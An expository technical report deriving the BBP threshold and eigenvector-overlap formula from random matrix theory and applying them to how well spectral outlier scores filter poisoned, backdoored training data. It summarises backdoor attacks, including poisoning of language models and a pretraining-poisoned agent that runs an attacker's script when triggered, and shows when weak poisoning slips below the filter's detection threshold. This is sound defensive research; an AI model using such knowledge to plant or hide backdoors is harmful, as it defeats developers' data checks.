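# Eigenvector overlap above the BBP threshold and the accuracy of filtering poisoned data by outlier score

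## Poisoned examples, outlier scores and the noisy top eigenvector

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker slips altered examples into a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained model has a flaw the attacker chose. Often the flaw is a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on an image or an odd string in a text, and then does what the attacker wanted. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017. That attack, BadNets, added a patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class.

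Such attacks need little poisoned data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 altered images to a class of 5,000 in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled photographs. The trained network misclassified close to 90% of test images that carried the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and then turned the model into a command-line agent using only clean data. For about 93% of requests that mentioned a file path containing a certain word, the agent ran a script from the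 attacker's server in at least one of 32 attempts. It scored the same as an unpoisoned model on ordinary benchmarks, so routine testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

A defender can instead inspect the training data. Tran and colleagues proposed a filter that gives every example an outlier score, discards the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model on the rest. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still lists it among the defences that clean a training set. The scores depend on a single direction, the top eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix, which is supposed to point from the clean examples toward the poisoned ones. With finite data, it points there only approximately. Random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, gives a formula for the size of this error, from which one can calculate how much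 poison the filter should catch.

### Representations, covariance and the outlier score

Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers. The list of d numbers from a chosen layer is the image's representation, a point in d-dimensional space. The filter works on representations because training tends to amplify the trigger, which is enough by itself to predict the target label. When Tran and colleagues tried their method on the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect.

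The running case here comes from Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, who worked with CIFAR-10 representations of d = 4,096 numbers and 5,000 clean images per label. With 250 poisoned images added, the class has n = 5,250 points. The aspect ratio, γ = d/n, is then 0.78. (These two teams divide the poison by the clean examples and so call 250 images 5%. As a share of the whole class, which is the meaning of the poison fraction ε from here on, they are 4.8%.)

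Subtracting the average of all the examples with one label centres them on zero. The variance of the centred points along a direction u, a vector of length 1, is the average of their squared projections onto u. This variance equals uᵀSu, where S is the d × d covariance matrix, so S gives the variance in every direction. The top eigenvector v is the direction with the largest variance, and the top eigenvalue is the variance along v. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes data by the few eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues.

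The outlier score of example i is its squared projection on the top eigenvector:

τᵢ = ((xᵢ − x̄) · v)²

where xᵢ is the example's representation and x̄ is the class average. The square is there because an eigenvector has no preferred sign: v and −v are equally good answers. Hayase and colleagues write the score as an absolute value, which puts the examples in the same order.

*Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, a 2006 genetics paper, explains why the direction of largest variance can separate two populations mixed in one sample. Members of a population resemble each other more than they resemble the sample as a whole, so a pattern that is positive for everyone in one population and negative for everyone in the other accounts for a lot of variance. PCA finds the pattern that accounts for the most. A poisoned class is also a mixture of two groups, though one is much larger than the other,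 so its direction of largest variance may be related to the poison.

### The two-group model

Suppose that clean representations scatter around a mean μ, with the same noise variance σ² in every direction. A fraction ε of the class is poisoned, and these points scatter in the same way around μ + Δ. The vector Δ is the mean gap. One can then write any point in the class as

x = μ + bΔ + σz

where b is 1 for a poisoned example (probability ε) and 0 for a clean one, and z is noise with variance 1 in every direction, independent of b. A variable that equals 1 with probability ε has variance ε(1−ε), so the covariance of the class is

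Cov(x) = σ²I + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first term, a multiple of the identity matrix I, is a round ball of noise. The second adds variance along Δ and nowhere else. Along Δ the total variance is σ²(1 + θ), where

θ = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/σ²

is the spike strength. Statisticians know this arrangement as a spiked covariance model, and Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, give many other uses for it, from heartbeat traces to stock returns.

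Suppose, for illustration, that the two means in the running case lie five noise standard deviations apart, so ‖Δ‖ = 5σ. With 250 poisoned points in 5,250, ε(1−ε) is 0.045 and θ is 1.13, so the poison roughly doubles the variance along Δ. If the attacker had used 125 images, θ would be about 0.6, since the spike strength is nearly proportional to the poison fraction for small ε. This fits NIST's report that, in practice, data cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data and worse against stealthier attacks.

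With these numbers, a defender who knew the direction of Δ could easily separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Most of the class is clean, so the class average lies very close to the clean mean. Measured from that average along Δ, the clean group is centred at −0.24σ and the poisoned group at +4.76σ. The average outlier score would be about 1.1σ² for a clean example and 23.7σ² for a poisoned one.

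The same gap is very hard to detect without knowing its direction. In 4,096 dimensions, noise puts a typical point about 64σ from the centre of its group, since √4,096 = 64, and a shift of 5σ barely changes that distance. The shift adds 25σ² to the squared distance, which varies between points with a standard deviation of about 91σ². Projecting on a random direction doesn't help either, because it typically preserves only about 1/64 of the gap. Tran and colleagues tried both methods on real representations, scoring examples by their length and by their projection on a random vector, and neither separated the poisoned images well enough.

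The two-group model makes the defender's task easier than it often is in practice, because it assumes that clean data have equal variance in every direction. Real clean data do not, and Hayase and colleagues found that the poison often differs from them along a direction in which they vary little. The top eigenvector may then follow ordinary variation among clean images, such as differences in pose or background, even with unlimited data. To correct for this, Hayase and colleagues estimate the clean covariance and rescale the data so that clean points vary equally in all directions, as the model assumes. The model also gives the poison a single mean, whereas an attacker can use several triggers and spread the poison over several directions. Without these two complications, the only source of error in the eigenvector is the limited number of examples.

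### Why the computed eigenvector is a noisy copy

The covariance formula above describes the population (the process that generates the points). The top eigenvector of that covariance is exactly Δ, scaled to length 1. A defender has only the n points in the class, so they compute the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix instead.

The distinction hardly matters in the setting of older textbooks, where d stays fixed while n grows. Johnstone and Paul explain that the sample eigenvectors then converge to the population ones, but that they may not when d is comparable with n. The running case suggests why. A 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the defender must estimate them all from 5,250 × 4,096, or 21.5 million, numbers. Each off-diagonal estimate has a random error of about σ²/√n, or 0.014σ². If Δ is spread evenly over the coordinates, it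 changes each entry by only θσ²/d, or 0.0003σ², which is about a fiftieth of the error.

PCA can still detect Δ because Δ's tiny contributions form a consistent pattern across the whole matrix. But PCA searches every direction in a 4,096-dimensional space for the largest variance, and among so many directions some will have a large sample variance by chance. In an example from Johnstone and Paul, the data have 100 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, yet the sample eigenvalues spread over an order of magnitude. For pure noise in high dimensions, the largest sample eigenvalue is close to σ²(1 + √γ)², which is about 3.5σ² at γ = 0.78.

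With a mean gap of 5σ, the poison gives a true variance of 2.1σ² along Δ, which is less than the variance that noise alone produces in the direction where it happens to be largest. The sample's top eigenvector is therefore a mix of Δ and directions where the noise happens to be large, because the sample variance is greatest somewhere between them, where both the poison and the noise contribute.

Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, showed the effect in a simulation with 1,024 observations in 2,048 dimensions. The signal's variance along its own direction was 100 times that of the noise, which made the signal far stronger than the spike in the running case, but the computed eigenvector was still visibly ragged in places where the true one was flat. They also proved that the angle between the computed and true directions shrinks to zero only if d/n does. When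 n is much larger than d, the angle is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as much data. For a class of 5,250 images, that means about 15,000 more, which a defender cannot get.

Johnstone and Paul (2018) call this inconsistency of eigenvectors perhaps the least recognised surprise of PCA in high dimensions, and *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) repeats the remark.

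The overlap β² is the natural measure of the damage. It is the squared cosine of the angle between the computed eigenvector and the true direction Δ, so it equals 1 for a perfect eigenvector. For a random direction in the running example, it averages 1/4,096. The formula for β² in terms of θ and γ emerged between the 1990s and 2007.

The overlap matters because projection on a tilted direction shrinks the gap between the groups. Their means end up β‖Δ‖ apart, while the noise has standard deviation σ along any direction fixed in advance. A gap of 5σ becomes 3.5σ at an overlap of one half, and 1.6σ at an overlap of one tenth. (The eigenvector is not quite fixed in advance, since the defender computes it from the same points that it will score. The exact distribution of the scores needs more care for that reason.)

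### Recall, precision and the removal budget

Once every example has a score, the defender must decide how many to remove. The removal budget is the fraction of the class to remove, written kε, where ε is the poison fraction and k is a multiplier. Tran and colleagues set k at 1.5. In the running case, this means removing 375 examples to get rid of 250 poisoned ones.

A filter's recall is the share of the poisoned examples that it removes, and its precision is the share of the removed examples that are poisoned. The table gives both for three hypothetical filters that each remove 375 examples from a class of 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned examples.

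| Filter | Poisoned removed | Clean removed | Poisoned left | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every poisoned example outranks every clean one | 250 | 125 | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| Partly informative scores | 200 | 175 | 50 | 80% | 53% |
| Scores unrelated to the poison | about 18 | about 357 | about 232 | 7% | 5% |

Even the ideal filter has a precision of only two thirds, because it removes 375 examples and 250 are poisoned. Precision equals recall divided by k whenever the defender knows ε and removes exactly a fraction kε of the class. A filter with k = 1.5 therefore removes more poisoned examples than clean ones only if its recall is above 75%, which here means catching at least 188 of the 250.

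Missing poisoned images is a more serious error than discarding clean ones. The ideal filter discards 125 clean images, or 2.5% of the clean data, which a developer can probably accept. But the poisoned images that a filter misses may be enough to reinstall the backdoor when the developer retrains. In experiments with a one-pixel trigger, Hayase and colleagues found that the attack became ineffective at around 64 poisoned images, while 125 still gave it a success rate of 63%. Based on those results, the 50 poisoned images left by the middle filter would probably be harmless, and the 232 left by the bottom one would not.

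The mean gap and how much of it remains after projection onto the computed eigenvector determine which row of the table a real filter resembles. How large must the overlap be for most of the highest-scoring examples to be poisoned?

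## How the overlap formula was found, 1990s to 2007

The size of the overlap depends on just two numbers, the spike strength θ and the aspect ratio γ. When d and n are both large, the overlap is close to

β² = (1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ) if θ > √γ

β² = 0 if θ ≤ √γ

As the poison gets weaker, the overlap between the computed eigenvector and the direction of the mean gap shrinks, reaching zero at a spike strength of √γ. Any weaker spike has no effect on the eigenvector's direction in the limit of large data. Physicists had derived the overlap formula by 1996, but their calculation was not rigorous. Mathematicians proved the corresponding result for the top eigenvalue in 2005, and the statistician Debashis Paul published a proof for the eigenvector in 2007.

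### Two clouds of points in statistical physics

In the early 1990s, some physicists were studying how neural networks learn, using methods they had developed for magnets and other materials. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes a problem that Biehl and Mietzner solved in 1993. The data form two Gaussian clouds in a space with many dimensions. Their distribution has two peaks along the line joining the clouds' centres and looks like ordinary noise in every perpendicular direction. PCA has to find the line from the points alone. This is the two-group model of a poisoned class, except that the two groups are equally large.

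Biehl and Mietzner treated the choice of direction as a physical system. The energy of each direction is minus the variance of the data along it, so the top eigenvector has the lowest energy. At a positive temperature, the system also visits other directions, with weights that decrease as their energy increases. The partition function Z is the sum of these weights over all directions, and one can calculate the system's average properties from ln Z. Lowering the temperature to zero leaves only the top eigenvector.

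The energies depend on the particular dataset, so the physicists needed the average of ln Z over all possible datasets. To find it, they used the replica method. They calculated the average of Zᵐ for whole numbers m, which amounts to studying m copies of the system at once, then treated m as a continuous variable and let it shrink to zero. No general theorem justifies that last step, although it often gives the right answer.

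The calculation produced a sharp transition. Below a critical number of points per dimension, the overlap was zero. Above it, the cosine of the angle grew as iron's magnetisation does when the iron cools below its critical temperature.

Buhot and Gordon (1999), in *Detection of two Gaussian clusters*, give the full formula for the cosine and credit it to papers that Reimann, Van den Broeck and Bex published in 1996. In the notation used here, its square is

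β² = (n/d − 1/θ²) / (n/d + 1/θ)

Multiplying the top and bottom by γ = d/n turns this into the formula above. Only the variance of the distribution along the line matters, not its shape, so a formula for two equal clouds can also describe a class that is 5% poisoned.

Physicists called the effect retarded learning, because PCA learns nothing from the first examples. Buhot and Gordon explain that it comes from a symmetry, since a direction and its opposite fit unlabeled data equally well. If the data are labeled, one can flip the sign of every point in one cloud and take an average, which gives some information about the direction from the start. A defender who already knew which examples were poisoned could do something similar, but could also remove those examples without a filter.

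Buhot and Gordon also found cases in which the best possible method without labels needed fewer points than PCA. The clouds in these cases were narrow along the line that joined them, and the variance along that line was only a little larger than in other directions. The threshold √γ is therefore a limit on PCA, and another method may find a cluster that PCA misses.

*Retarded Learning*, from 2001, put part of this work on firmer ground with exact upper and lower bounds on the number of examples below which no method can learn the direction. In 2003, Hoyle and Rattray, in *Limiting form of the sample covariance eigenspectrum in PCA and kernel PCA*, used the replica method to work out what happens to the eigenvalues. They found that above the threshold each spike pushes one sample eigenvalue out of the range that noise fills, to

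λ = σ²(1+θ)(1 + γ/θ)

The true variance along the spike is σ²(1+θ), so PCA overstates it by a factor of 1 + γ/θ. Halkjær and Winther had earlier calculated the eigenvalue as σ²(1+θ), with no bias, because they assumed a strong signal. Hoyle and Rattray checked their own result with a second method that didn't use replicas and needed weaker assumptions about the data. *Phase transition in PCA with missing data* (2019) traces the physicists' work on the problem back to 1992 and describes a later paper by Hoyle and Rattray, from 2007, as particularly detailed.

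### The proofs for the eigenvalue and the eigenvector

Statisticians began with the eigenvalues. The upper limit of the pure-noise eigenvalues is called the Marchenko–Pastur edge, and it equals (1+√γ)² when the noise variance is 1. In real datasets, such as speech recordings, a few eigenvalues often lie well above the rest. Johnstone proposed the spiked model as a simple explanation, which raised the question of how strong a spike must be to produce an eigenvalue above the edge.

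In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved where the threshold lies for Gaussian data with complex entries and at least as many samples as dimensions. Péché had already shown that when n = d, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge if the variance along the spike is below 2. The three proved that the critical variance is exactly 2 in this case and 1 + √γ in general, which corresponds to θ = √γ. At or below this threshold, the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge. Above it, it converges to (1+θ)(1 + γ/θ), as Hoyle and Rattray had calculated.

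Baik, Ben Arous and Péché also found how much the largest eigenvalue varies from one dataset to another. Below the threshold, the variation shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3) and follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, which also describes the largest eigenvalue of pure noise. Above the threshold, it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/2), and for a single spike it follows a normal distribution. This change at θ = √γ is now called the BBP transition, after their initials.

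Baik and colleagues proved the threshold for complex-valued data, which are common in wireless communication. They could only conjecture that the same threshold holds for real-valued data, such as a neural network's representations. They wrote that the critical value came from a detail of their computations and that they did not yet have an intuitive reason for it.

*Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2005) soon removed most of the restrictions. Its proof covers real and complex data and any ratio of d to n. The independent random variables behind the data must share one distribution with a finite fourth moment, which rules out very heavy tails, but that distribution need not be Gaussian. In one simulation with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, two directions had true variances of 3 and 4, for which the theory predicts sample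 eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. Gaussian data gave 3.78 and 4.59, and data built from random values of +1 and −1 gave 3.76 and 4.67. Baik and Silverstein warned that a spike below the threshold leaves no eigenvalue outside the noise and so goes undetected.

These theorems are about eigenvalues, but an outlier score depends on the eigenvector. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, proved the corresponding result for eigenvectors, for Gaussian data with fewer dimensions than samples. A poisoned class is not quite Gaussian, because its points form a large group and a small one along the mean gap.

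*Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (Johnstone and Yang, 2018) states the overlap theorem without that condition. The data can have any distribution with finite fourth moments along the spike, as long as the noise in the other directions is independent of the component along the spike. Lee and colleagues had proved this version in 2010. The theorem in this form covers the two-group model with Gaussian noise, for any fixed poison fraction and any aspect ratio.

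### Deriving the threshold and the overlap

Johnstone and Yang reduce the problem to one equation with one unknown. Using the dot products between examples gives a shorter derivation of the same equation.

If the noise variance is 1 and the first coordinate axis points along Δ, each centred example has one coordinate with variance 1+θ and d−1 noise coordinates with variance 1. The vector a contains the first coordinates of all n examples, and the matrix Z contains the noise coordinates, with one column per example. The full data matrix X is Z with a added as its top row.

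**Separating the spike from the noise.** The sample covariance S = XXᵀ/n has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the n × n matrix G = XᵀX/n, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of examples, divided by n. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so G splits into two parts:

G = C + aaᵀ/n, where C = ZᵀZ/n

C contains only noise. The other part, aaᵀ/n, has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of the same vector a.

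**Reducing the matrix to one equation.** Let q be an eigenvector of G with length 1 and eigenvalue λ. Rearranging Gq = λq gives

(λI − C)q = a(aᵀq)/n

The bracket aᵀq is just a number, so q must be a multiple of (λI − C)⁻¹a. Multiplying both sides by aᵀ(λI − C)⁻¹ and cancelling aᵀq leaves

1 = aᵀ(λI − C)⁻¹a / n

The only unknown here is λ.

**Averaging out the randomness.** The entries of a are independent of the noise matrix C and have variance 1+θ. With many examples, the right-hand side is therefore very close to its average, and the equation becomes

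1 = (1+θ) g(λ)

where g(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − c) over the n eigenvalues c of C.

**Finding the outlier.** For pure noise, Marchenko and Pastur showed how λ and g depend on each other. In the form that Baik and Silverstein use, apart from a change of sign, the relation is

λ = 1/g + γ/(1 − g)

The previous step requires g = 1/(1+θ), so 1/g = 1+θ and γ/(1 − g) = γ(1+θ)/θ. The outlier is at their sum, (1+θ)(1 + γ/θ).

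This solution is valid only if λ lies above all the noise eigenvalues. When λ is very large, g is close to zero. As λ decreases toward the upper edge of the noise eigenvalues, every term 1/(λ − c) grows, and so does g. But g stays finite at the edge because only a few noise eigenvalues lie very close to it. The edge is the lowest value that λ reaches in the relation above as g increases from zero. Setting the derivative of λ with respect to g to zero gives 1/g² = γ/(1 − g)², so at the edge g = 1/(1+√γ) and λ = (1+√γ)².

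Above the edge, g is therefore smaller than 1/(1+√γ). It can equal 1/(1+θ) only if θ is larger than √γ, so a weaker spike produces no eigenvalue outside the noise.

**Finding the overlap.** The top eigenvector of S is v = Xq/√(nλ). Its first coordinate is its component along Δ, so

β² = (aᵀq)²/(nλ)

Before scaling to length 1, q is (λI − C)⁻¹a. The dot product of this vector with a is n, by the equation for λ. Its squared length is close to n(1+θ)h, where h is the average of 1/(λ − c)² over the noise eigenvalues. Substituting both gives

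β² = 1 / [λ(1+θ)h]

Since h is minus the derivative of g, differentiating the Marchenko–Pastur relation gives h = 1/[(1+θ)²(1 − γ/θ²)]. Substituting this value and the outlier's position gives the formula for β².

The average h also explains why the eigenvector's overlap with the true direction falls to zero at the threshold. When the outlier is only just above the edge, the noise eigenvalues just below it make 1/(λ − c)² very large. The vector v then consists almost entirely of noise directions whose sample variance is nearly as large as the outlier's. Below the threshold the equation has no solution, so a separate argument is needed to show that the overlap stays at zero, as Johnstone and Yang's theorem states.

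Part of this result predates the discovery of the threshold. Lawley derived an approximation for sample eigenvalues in powers of 1/n, which *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) reproduces. For a single spike, his first correction puts the eigenvalue at almost exactly (1+θ)(1 + γ/θ), but the expression does not show that it stops applying at θ = √γ.

The method also works for other kinds of noise if one replaces g with the function for that noise. In *The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012) do this for a large family of noise matrices, covering both v and q, which has one entry per example.

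### What the formula gives for a poisoned class

In the running case, γ is close to 0.8, so the threshold is √0.8 = 0.894 and the Marchenko–Pastur edge is 3.59. The table gives predictions for several spike strengths, with a much smaller aspect ratio for comparison. Eigenvalues are in units of the noise variance.

| Spike strength θ | True variance along the gap | Top sample eigenvalue, γ = 0.8 | Overlap, γ = 0.8 | Angle, γ = 0.8 | Overlap, γ = 0.01 |
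|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.59 | 0 | 90° | 0.97 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 71° | 0.98 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.67 | 0.27 | 59° | 0.98 |
| 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.90 | 0.46 | 47° | 0.99 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.20 | 0.57 | 41° | 0.99 |

At γ = 0.8, raising the poison strength θ from 1.0 to 1.2 more than doubles the overlap. Even at θ = 2, when the true variance along the gap is three times the noise variance, the computed eigenvector is 41° from the gap.

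At γ = 0.01 the threshold is only 0.1, and every spike in the table gives an eigenvector that nearly matches the true direction. But with 4,096-dimensional representations, a defender would need about 410,000 images in the class to reach that ratio. The defender could instead reduce the representation to about 50 dimensions, which helps only if those dimensions preserve most of the mean gap.

With 250 poisoned images and a mean gap of 5σ, θ is 1.13 and γ is 0.78, so the formula gives an overlap of 0.23. Projection on the computed eigenvector would shrink the gap to about 2.4σ. Halving the poison to 125 images lowers θ to about 0.6, well below the threshold, and the predicted overlap falls to zero, so the defender loses the whole signal. In the large-data limit, the eigenvector carries information about the poisoned images only if the attacker adds more than about 190 of them at this mean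 gap.

When the spike is strong, the threshold has little effect and the shortfall 1 − β² is roughly γ/θ. For Johnstone and Lu's simulation, the formula gives an overlap of 0.98, so their noisy eigenvector was less than 10° from the true one.

### Near the threshold with finite data

The behaviour changes abruptly at θ = √γ only when d and n are infinite. Biehl and Mietzner also ran simulations in 1,000 dimensions, and Kinzel shows that the overlaps in these simulations rose smoothly through the critical point.

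Bloemendal, Knowles and colleagues (2014), in *On the principal components of sample covariance matrices*, worked out how wide the blurred region is. If K is the smaller of d and n, the transition takes place while θ/√γ is within about K^(−1/3) of 1. Just above the threshold, the outlier's height above the edge grows only as (θ/√γ − 1)², while the largest noise eigenvalue varies randomly by an amount of order K^(−2/3). The outlier therefore stands clear of the noise only when θ/√γ − 1 is larger than about K^(−1/3).

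For K = 4,096, the cube root is 16, so the blurring affects spike strengths within roughly 6% of the threshold. In the running case that range is about 0.83 to 0.94, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. A spike strength of 1.13 is 28% above the threshold, far enough for the formula to be a reasonable guide. For Biehl and Mietzner's 1,000 dimensions, the same rule puts the blurring within about 10% of the threshold.

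Bloemendal and colleagues also found that a spike below the threshold still has a small effect on the eigenvectors, even though one cannot detect it from the eigenvalues. When d and n are of similar size, the overlap is of order 1/[d(1 − θ/√γ)²]. With 125 poisoned images, this is roughly ten times the overlap of a random direction but well under 1%, so the projected gap would be only a fraction of σ. Very close to the threshold, the overlap grows to about d^(−1/3), or 6% in 4,096 dimensions. A defender may therefore get slightly more information than the limiting formula predicts, but not enough to separate the groups.

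They showed that, above the threshold, the eigenvector lies close to a cone around the true direction, with an angle given by β². If the outlier is well clear of the noise, the rest of the eigenvector is equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to the spike. Their results allow the signal and noise to have different distributions, and also hold after subtracting the sample mean, as the filter does.

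It can be hard to tell from the eigenvalues whether a dataset is above the threshold. In *Spectrum Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) added spikes of increasing strength to simulated noise with d/n = 0.191. The threshold in this report's notation is θ = 0.44, but their test first flagged an outlier at about θ = 0.96, more than twice that. Much of the gap came from the safety margin they required between the outlier and the noise, since another estimate, based on where the curves crossed, came within a few percent of the theoretical threshold.

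The overlap formula gives 0.66 at the point where their test first flagged the spike, so an eigenvector can be informative before its eigenvalue stands out. In the running case with 250 poisoned images, the predicted top eigenvalue is 3.60, less than 2% above the edge of 3.55, but the overlap is already 0.23. A defender who plots the eigenvalues could easily conclude that the class was clean. Unequal variances in the clean data make the plot harder to read, because they can push eigenvalues far beyond the edge without any poison.

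## From the eigenvector to the scores of individual points, 2010 to 2021

The filter uses the eigenvector only to rank examples. In the running case, the computed eigenvector is 61° from the mean gap. Whether that is close enough for ranking depends on how far apart the poisoned and clean examples are after projection.

The separation D is the distance between the average projections of the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the noise in those projections. The two groups' bell curves overlap heavily at D = 1 and hardly at all at D = 5.

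### New examples

The calculation is easiest for an example that played no part in computing the eigenvector v, such as an image that arrives later. Set the noise variance σ² to 1. The noise in the new example is independent of v, so its projection on v has variance exactly 1. The means of the two groups are β‖Δ‖ apart along v, and therefore D² = β²‖Δ‖². The definition of the spike strength gives ‖Δ‖² = θ/(ε(1−ε)), and inserting the overlap formula leads to

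D² = (θ² − γ) / [(θ + γ) ε(1−ε)] if θ > √γ

D² = 0 if θ ≤ √γ

At a mean gap of 5σ, D is 2.4 with 250 poisoned images and 3.9 with 500. It cannot exceed 5, the value for a defender who knows the direction of the gap exactly.

### The examples that produced the eigenvector

However, the filter scores the same n examples from which it computed v, and each of them has pulled v slightly toward itself. Unlike the noise in a new example, the noise in these examples is not independent of v, so the calculation above does not apply.

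One can instead look at all n projections together. The derivation of the overlap used v = Xq/√(nλ), where q is the top eigenvector of the matrix of dot products between examples. Multiplying by Xᵀ gives the list of projections, Xᵀv = √(nλ) q. So q is the list of projections scaled to length 1, with one entry per example.

Let ℓ be the list of true labels, with 1−ε for each poisoned example and −ε for each clean one, also scaled to length 1. The squared cosine of the angle between q and ℓ is the sample-side overlap α². It is also the squared correlation between the projections and the labels. For Gaussian noise, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi found that above the threshold it approaches

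α² = (1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + 1/θ)

This is the formula for β² with 1/θ in place of γ/θ in the denominator, and it equals the product of θ/(1+θ) and 1 − γ/θ². The first factor is the squared correlation between the labels and the projections on the true direction, which is less than 1 because the projections contain some noise even when the eigenvector is perfect. Using v instead of the true direction multiplies this by the second factor, 1 − γ/θ². Lee, Zou and Wright (2010), in *Convergence and Prediction of Principal Component Scores in High-Dimensional Settings*, proved that the second factor equals the squared correlation between the projections on v and those on the true direction. In the running case this squared correlation is 0.39, while the squared cosine between the two directions is 0.23. The correlation is higher because both sets of projections contain the difference between the groups.

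To get D from α², split q into a part along ℓ and a part perpendicular to it:

q = αℓ + √(1−α²) w

where w has length 1. The entries of ℓ for a poisoned and a clean example differ by 1/√(nε(1−ε)). After multiplication by √(nλ), the gap between the group means is therefore α√(λ/(ε(1−ε))), and the noise variance is λ(1−α²). Inserting λ = (1+θ)(1+γ/θ) and the formula for α² gives

gap = β‖Δ‖ × (θ+γ)/θ

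noise standard deviation = (θ+γ)/θ

The gap and the noise are both larger by a factor of (θ+γ)/θ for the examples that produced the eigenvector than for new examples. This factor cancels in the ratio of gap to noise, so D is the same for both groups. The table gives the values for the running case.

| Running case, in units of σ | Gap between group means | Noise | Separation D |
|---|---|---|---|
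| Projection on the true direction | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| New example, computed eigenvector | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Example used to compute the eigenvector | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

A defender sees the scores in the bottom row. They average about 18σ² for a poisoned example and 2.9σ² for a clean one. The groups are 4.1σ apart, which is close to the true gap of 5σ, but this distance makes the eigenvector look much better than it is because the noise has also grown.

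Lee and colleagues studied the effect as a problem for people who apply an old eigenvector to new data. They proved that the typical size of a new example's projection is θ/(θ+γ) times that of an old one. In the running case this shrinkage factor is 0.59. Their intended application was genetics, where researchers often compute the eigenvectors from one group of people and then project others onto them. In one simulation they drew 100 training samples and 100 test samples from three subpopulations, with 5,000 variables per sample. The test samples' projections were much closer to zero than those of training samples from the same subpopulations. The estimated shrinkage factors were 0.465 for the first eigenvector and 0.329 for the second, and dividing the test projections by these factors made them comparable to the training projections.

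The same thing would happen to a defender who chose a cutoff from the training set's scores and used it to screen new images. The cutoff would be too high, and many poisoned images would pass. The problem doesn't arise when the defender removes a fixed share of the class, because the ranking is equally good within both sets.

### Why the noise is Gaussian and the inflation uniform

D describes the two groups fully only if the noise in the projections has a bell-shaped distribution, which it does because of a symmetry. Suppose the noise in the data is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and arrange it in a matrix with one column per example. Mixing the columns by a rotation doesn't change the matrix's distribution. If the rotation leaves ℓ fixed, the signal doesn't change, so the rotated dataset is exactly as probable as the original. But the rotation turns w, the noisy part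 of q, so w is equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to ℓ.

Löffler, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Optimality of Spectral Clustering in the Gaussian Mixture Model*, state this as a lemma and use it to bound clustering errors. When n is in the thousands, each coordinate of a random unit vector in n dimensions is very close to normally distributed, with variance 1/n, so the noise in the projections is close to normal too. Löffler and colleagues point out that this exact symmetry holds only for Gaussian noise with equal variance in all directions, and that their sharpest theorem depends on it.

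A different argument explains why the gap and the noise grow by the same factor. Take one example x out of the class and compute the eigenvector v₋ from the rest. The projection of x on v₋ is f = x·v₋, which behaves like the projection of a new example. Putting x back adds xxᵀ/n to the covariance matrix and tilts the eigenvector slightly toward x:

v ≈ v₋ + (p/n) R x

Here p = x·v is the projection that the filter uses, and R is the inverse of λI − S₋ on the directions perpendicular to v₋, where S₋ is the covariance matrix without x. Taking the dot product of both sides with x gives

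p ≈ f + p × (xᵀRx)/n

The last term is the example's influence on its own projection. The quantity xᵀRx/n is a sum over thousands of noisy coordinates, so it is almost the same for every example, and the Marchenko–Pastur relation gives its value as γ/(θ+γ). Solving for p gives p ≈ f(θ+γ)/θ. In the running case, the factor multiplying f is 1.69 and varies by only 2 or 3% between examples. The filter therefore ranks examples almost exactly as it would if it scored each one with an eigenvector computed from all the others.

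This holds only if the examples have similar amounts of noise, because xᵀRx grows with the squared length of x. If one clean image in the running case has twice the usual noise variance, its influence on its own projection also doubles, from 0.41 to 0.82, and the inflation factor rises from 1.7 to 5.4. Its projection is then typically 7.7σ in size, well above the poisoned group's average of 3.9σ, although it would be only 1.4σ on an independently computed eigenvector. So an unusually noisy clean image can rank above most of the poisoned images.

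Abbe, Fan and Wang (2022), in *An ℓp theory of PCA and spectral clustering*, reduce this problem by setting the diagonal of the dot-product matrix to zero, which removes each example's product with itself. They then compute the eigenvector q as before and prove that this version of PCA improves on the ordinary one when the noise varies between examples.

### How large the overlap must be

Because D² = β²‖Δ‖², the overlap needed for filtering depends on the gap, and a small overlap is enough if the gap is large enough. When the poison is rare, the gap has to be large for PCA to detect it at all, because the threshold θ = √γ corresponds to a squared gap of √γ/(ε(1−ε)).

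For the running case's aspect ratio of 0.78, the table compares the smallest gap that affects the eigenvector with the gap needed for a separation of 3.

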